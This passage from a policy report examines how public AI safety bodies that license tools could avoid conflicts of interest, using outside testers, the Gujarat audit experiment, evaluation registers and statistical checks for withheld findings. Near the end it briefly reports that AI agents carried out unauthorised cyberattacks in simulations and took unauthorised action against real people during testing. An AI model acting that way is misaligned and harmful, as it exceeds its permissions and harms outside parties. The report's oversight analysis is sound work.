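Korn's rule suits AI safety better than it suits medicine. Another team can often test a monitoring tool in weeks, without recruiting patients or building a hospital unit, so McKinney's argument about lost time is weaker here. The body should send its licensed inventions to outside testers by default. If a test needs secret data or security clearance that only the body's own staff have, someone outside the body should confirm this, and McKinney's safeguards should then apply.

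#### The Gujarat experiment

Outside testers are not independent if the owner can choose and pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with pollution audits. Since 1996 it had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

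Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
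- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The changes reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

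The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Separating the effects would have required other groups of plants, such as one with randomly assigned auditors but no repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year, but it does not come from the random comparison. They also think the changes reinforce each other. Higher pay alone, for instance, would not stop an auditor from also taking a bribe.

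A founder should therefore copy the whole package of safeguards rather than pick the cheapest one. For a licensed AI tool, an outside official could choose testers at random from a list of qualified candidates and pay them a flat fee. A second team could then repeat a fifth of the tests. Paying testers for accuracy would be harder to copy, because two careful teams may disagree about how dangerous an AI agent's behaviour is, whereas they should get similar pollution readings from the same chimney.

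The experiment studied fees from companies rather than royalties, and the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. It is still the strongest evidence for any safeguard in this section because it compared randomly chosen groups and checked the reports against independent measurements.

#### Independence rules for AI auditors

Kalkar and colleagues want a similar system for AI. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work. It would pay no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since a bonus for faults could encourage exaggeration.

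Some of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI and could receive money from such a fund, so they have an interest in the proposal too. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They think payment by the audited company is risky and list alternatives, including insurers, regulators and an industry levy, but recommend none because there is so little evidence. They also propose public registers of conflicts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

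American states have begun to pass laws on independent evaluation of AI. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to be audited yearly from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them. California's law, passed in September, sets up a system for approving evaluators but does not require companies to use them.

These proposals were written for private evaluators, but one rule would directly affect a public body that licenses its tools. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A monitoring tool is a kind of repair, so under this rule the institute in the worked example could license its tool to the cloud company or test the company's AI agents, but not both. This is simpler than managing the conflict, and a founder could adopt the rule without waiting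 for a common fund.

### Making sure the rules are used

American universities have had decades to write rules for institutional conflicts of interest, and many have not done so. McCoy, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Managing institutional conflicts*, collected the results of three earlier studies:

| Year | Institutions | Share with a policy on institutional conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Medical schools | 38 per cent had a written policy |
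| 2011 | Institutions with NIH grants | 44 per cent had a written policy |
| 2016 | Top research institutions by funding | 28 per cent had a publicly available policy |

The studies covered different institutions and the last one counted only public policies, so the figures do not show a rise and then a fall. Federal health research rules cover individual scientists' conflicts of interest but not institutions', which may explain some of the gap. In the 2016 study, only 15 per cent of institutions had set up the special committee that their professional association recommended.

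A written policy may also do little if the people who apply it do not know about the licences. McCoy and colleagues interviewed 25 administrators who handled conflicts of interest at well-funded American universities, medical schools and research hospitals. When asked what would help, they mentioned better communication with the technology transfer office far more often than better policies. One said of that office's reports, "I don't know what information I'm not getting". Another learned of conflicts only after the university had arranged a clinical trial, when changing the researcher's role was slow and awkward.

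One institution required a committee to approve a start-up's licence before the company was formed. Another gave its conflicts office access to the licence database, and staff searched it every month for deals that people had forgotten to report. The association recommends a report at least every three months. In the worked example, the institute's share of the cloud company's royalty would reach £2.1 million in that time.

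McCoy and colleagues did not interview technology transfer staff, so their interviews cover only one side. None of these studies tested whether a policy or a shared database made research more honest. Better communication is still worthwhile, because a conflicts officer needs to know that a licence exists to keep the inventor off a test.

A public safety body should give its conflicts officer direct access to every licence, including drafts, and the power to stop a deal until the body has arranged outside testing. The officer should report to the board rather than to the director, who has to balance the budget. The testers do not need the same access, and they have less reason to treat a product gently if they do not know that it earns money. In a small institute they will probably find out anyway, so secrecy should only supplement the other safeguards.

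## Checking whether findings are being held back

Outsiders cannot tell from a safety body's publications alone which findings it has held back. An auditor, parliamentary committee or journalist therefore needs a register in which staff list each evaluation before they know its results. They can then compare the evaluations the body started with those it published, and see whether it treats products that earn it money differently.

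### A register of evaluations begun

Medical ethics committees already keep similar records. In Germany a study on people cannot legally begin until a committee approves it, so the committee's files include studies that nobody published. *A multi-state model analysis of the time from ethical approval to publication* (Blümle, Haag and colleagues, 2020) followed 806 studies that the University of Freiburg's committee had approved between 2000 and 2002. About ten years later, the investigators had published 49 per cent of them.

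The researchers could find the completion year in the files for only 23 per cent of the completed studies, so they had to estimate how long most results had waited for publication. Investigators had also stopped 128 studies early and published a quarter of those, compared with 63 per cent of the completed ones. A safety body's register should therefore include abandoned evaluations, because stopping a test that is going badly is an easy way to avoid a bad result.

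| What staff record | When | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The question, the system's version and the method | Before testing | A change of question after an awkward result |
| The planned publication date | Before testing | Endless further checks |
| Any licence or shares that the result could affect | Before testing | A later claim that there was no conflict |
| Requests for access that a company refused | On the day | Gaps that the company caused |
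| The date testing ended, or why it stopped early | On the day | Tests that staff dropped because they were going badly |
| The result: favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive | Before managers see a draft | Relabelling of bad results |
| The outcome: published, delayed or withheld, with the reason and who approved it | Within a week | Decisions that nobody will admit to |

Staff should send each entry to an outside body, such as the national audit office, on the day they make it, so that nobody can rewrite it later. Secret evaluations need entries too. The public version could give a number, the dates and a general subject, while an auditor with security clearance reads the rest.

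Staff could still run a quick trial and register the evaluation only if they liked the result. To catch this, an auditor can compare the register with the body's computing bills and with companies' records of when they gave it access to a model.

### Five tests

#### The share of results published

The most useful check is to compare the share of unfavourable results the body publishes about products in which it has a licensing interest with the share it publishes about other products. If it published 70 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second, the licences may be the reason. But if it also published only 70 per cent of the favourable results about licensed products, both kinds are probably being held back for another reason, such as protecting the licensee's trade secrets.

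Security classification could produce the same gap if the licensed products were mostly cyber tools. An auditor should compare cyber tests with other cyber tests, and an outsider with security clearance should read the withheld reports. Some results are also too weak to publish. According to a review that Blümle and colleagues cite, medical investigators most often blame lack of time or low priority for unpublished studies, then unimportant results and rejection by journals. To check a claim that a result was too weak, the auditor can ask an outside expert to judge the method before seeing the result.

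#### The time to publication

Unfavourable results are often published late even when nobody is earning royalties. Blümle and colleagues cite medical research in which positive results appeared about one to three years sooner than negative ones. A delay is therefore weak evidence by itself that an institution is holding findings back. An auditor should check whether the delay is longer for licensed products than for others.

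Unfavourable results may take longer to publish because they need extra checks or because the company needs time to repair a fault. Both reasons apply equally to products without a licence. It also helps to see at which stage the delay occurred. A three-month wait for a manager to approve the final draft needs an explanation, whereas the same gap between the last test and the first draft may mean that the testers were busy.

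The calculation of publication delay must include results that are still unpublished, because leaving them out makes the delay look shorter. The median time from approval to publication was four years for the published Freiburg studies, but ten years when the unpublished ones were included.

#### Repeat evaluations by an outsider

Counting publications cannot reveal whether a report was softened or a test was designed to be easy to pass. An outside team should therefore repeat a random sample of evaluations, including favourable ones. Repeating a fifth of all evaluations would match the share rechecked in the Gujarat experiment.

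Honest teams can get different results because a developer has updated the model or the same model gives different answers on different days. The AI Security Institute has also found that limits on computing power affect how capable an AI agent appears. An outside team checking the institution's results needs the same model version and computing limits, and both teams should run each task several times.

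Honest errors should favour the licensee about as often as they count against it. If ten repeats disagree with the originals, there is about a 5 per cent chance that eight or more of the original errors would favour the licensee by luck alone, so this test can give useful evidence from quite a small number of disagreements.

#### Anonymous staff surveys

A staff survey may reveal pressure that was never recorded in the register. It should ask about events rather than motives, such as whether anyone asked staff to delay, soften or drop a finding in the past two years, and whether the institution had a financial interest in the product concerned. The New Zealand Association of Scientists has asked researchers similar questions about speaking in public.

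The survey should ask what the manager wanted changed, because a manager who asks for clearer wording may only be doing a good job. It should also ask how many separate incidents there were, because five people may all report the same argument. In a team of 20, a detailed answer can identify its author, so an outside organisation should collect the replies and release only totals.

#### Topics never studied

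The register does not record evaluations that nobody proposed, but an outsider can look for these gaps by comparing the subjects the body covers with those covered by similar institutes or in its own earlier work. In August, a Democratic congressman made the second comparison in a letter asking the US commerce secretary why the American AI centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

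An institution may drop a subject because it has too few staff, because another agency has taken it over, or because a company refuses access, as Anthropic did in the cases Kelly reported in September 2026. The British institute said in 2024 that it could not test every released model and that it chose those it thought most likely to be dangerous. To check such choices, staff could score all proposals for risk before anyone considers income, and keep the rejected ones. An auditor would then check whether managers had turned down high-scoring proposals about licensed products.

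### The method applied to medical studies

*Public availability of results of observational studies evaluating an intervention* (Baudart, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compares studies with and without industry funding. From a public register, the researchers chose 489 studies that followed patients receiving a treatment and planned to measure a safety outcome. Companies had fully or partly funded 334 of them. The researchers searched for a journal article on each study and wrote to the sponsor or lead investigator when they found none.

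Within 24 months of completion, investigators had published 13.2 per cent of the industry-funded studies and 38.7 per cent of the others. The industry studies were also larger, typically with about 500 participants compared with 80 in the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for size, location, purpose, type of treatment and when the sponsor had registered the study. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.39, which means that, at any given time, an unpublished industry-funded study was about 39 per cent as likely to be published next as a similar unpublished study with other funding.

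The companies had released many results elsewhere, so this is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. When Baudart and colleagues also counted results on the register and on sponsors' own websites, results from 55 per cent of the industry-funded studies and 44 per cent of the others were public at 24 months. The adjusted hazard ratio became 1.16, with a plausible range from 0.88 to 1.52, so there was no reliable difference between the groups.

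The second comparison also does not prove that the companies were honest. The researchers did not compare favourable results with unfavourable ones, so a company could have released its good results and withheld the bad ones without changing the totals. Sponsors registered only 23 per cent of the studies before they began, and 30 per cent after they had finished. A sponsor who already knows the result can choose not to register the study at all.

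A published report can still leave out the important finding. In 33 of 242 studies with public results, the report left out all or part of a main safety outcome that the sponsor had listed on the register. An auditor of an AI safety body should therefore check each report against the question in the register.

The Freiburg study found a similar gap. Among completed studies, commercial funding was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.43 for journal publication, and unstated funding with an even lower ratio of 0.37. Commercial pressure cannot easily explain the lower ratio unless many of the studies with unstated funding had company money.

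The two studies also had very different response rates when they asked investigators what had happened. Baudart and colleagues contacted people responsible for 241 studies and got 52 replies. The Freiburg survey had the ethics committee's support and a response rate of 91 per cent. An auditor with official backing will probably learn much more than a journalist who sends the same questions.

### How many evaluations a statistical test needs

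Suppose a body normally publishes 90 per cent of its unfavourable results, but only 70 per cent when it has a licensing interest. An auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)² = 59

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The middle bracket accounts for chance variation in the two percentages, and the last bracket is the difference the auditor is looking for. A slightly more exact formula gives 62, so about 60 is a reasonable target.

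A body that does 30 evaluations a year, half of them with a licensing interest, adds 15 a year to each group. It would need four years to collect 60 unfavourable results in each group if every evaluation produced one, and eight years if only half did.

| Share published when there is a licensing interest, against 90% otherwise | Unfavourable results needed in each group | Years if all results are unfavourable | Years if half are |
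|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 200 | 13 | 27 |
| 70% | About 60 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | About 20 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

A small body could therefore withhold an extra tenth of its unfavourable findings for more than a decade before this test was likely to detect it. Parliament can learn almost nothing from a result that is not statistically significant after one year.

### What a small body can show instead

A small body can account for every evaluation individually. If it does 30 a year and publishes 70 to 90 per cent of them, the auditor has only three to nine unpublished files to read. For each one, the auditor can check the planned publication date, why it was missed and who approved the delay. One long-overdue unfavourable result about a licensed product, with no acceptable reason for the delay, is enough to justify an investigation.

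A clean record is limited evidence that a body is not improperly withholding findings. If the auditor examines all 15 evaluations with a licensing interest in one year and finds nothing wrong, the body's underlying rate of improper withholding could still be as high as 18 per cent, because a body with that rate would have a clean year about one time in 20. After 60 clean evaluations, the upper limit on that rate falls to about 5 per cent.

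Several institutes could combine their registers to get answers sooner. Four similar institutes would together collect 60 evaluations in each group in a year. This would work only if enough of them had licensing income, which few do now. Also, if only one of the four held back findings, the problem might not show up in the combined average.

### What public AI safety bodies disclose now

Neither the British nor the American body appears to publish a list of the evaluations it has started. The British institute does publish many results, including some that companies would probably have preferred to keep private. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also disclosed that during its own testing, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

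These reports show that the UK's AI Security Institute publishes some bad news, but not how much it withholds. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would keep details of its methods confidential. Officials said it had tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Raconteur's undated article *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted published performance tests on only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

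The institute did not necessarily suppress the other 14, because some of its reports combine results from many models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on research on more than 30 systems, but it mostly gives combined results and is not meant to compare models or developers. An outsider therefore can't match each evaluation with a result.

The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement did not list the evaluations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements.

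In June the Trump administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal (Hsiao, 2026). Later that month, Senator Budd's office wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried.

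Despite the halt, the British institute published a joint assessment with the American centre in July. The assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind leading American models in cyber capability. That result suited American companies, but one report is not enough to show that officials chose to publish it for that reason. A register would let outsiders see whether the centre had finished other assessments at the same time, and what they found.

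Members of Congress could notice this case because reports stopped suddenly. If the centre had kept publishing and left out one report in ten, the omissions would have been much harder to notice. Journalists may not be able to obtain withheld findings through information requests either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. A legislature that wants outsiders to be able to check a safety body should therefore require the register in the law that founds the body, with a fixed date each year for publishing it.
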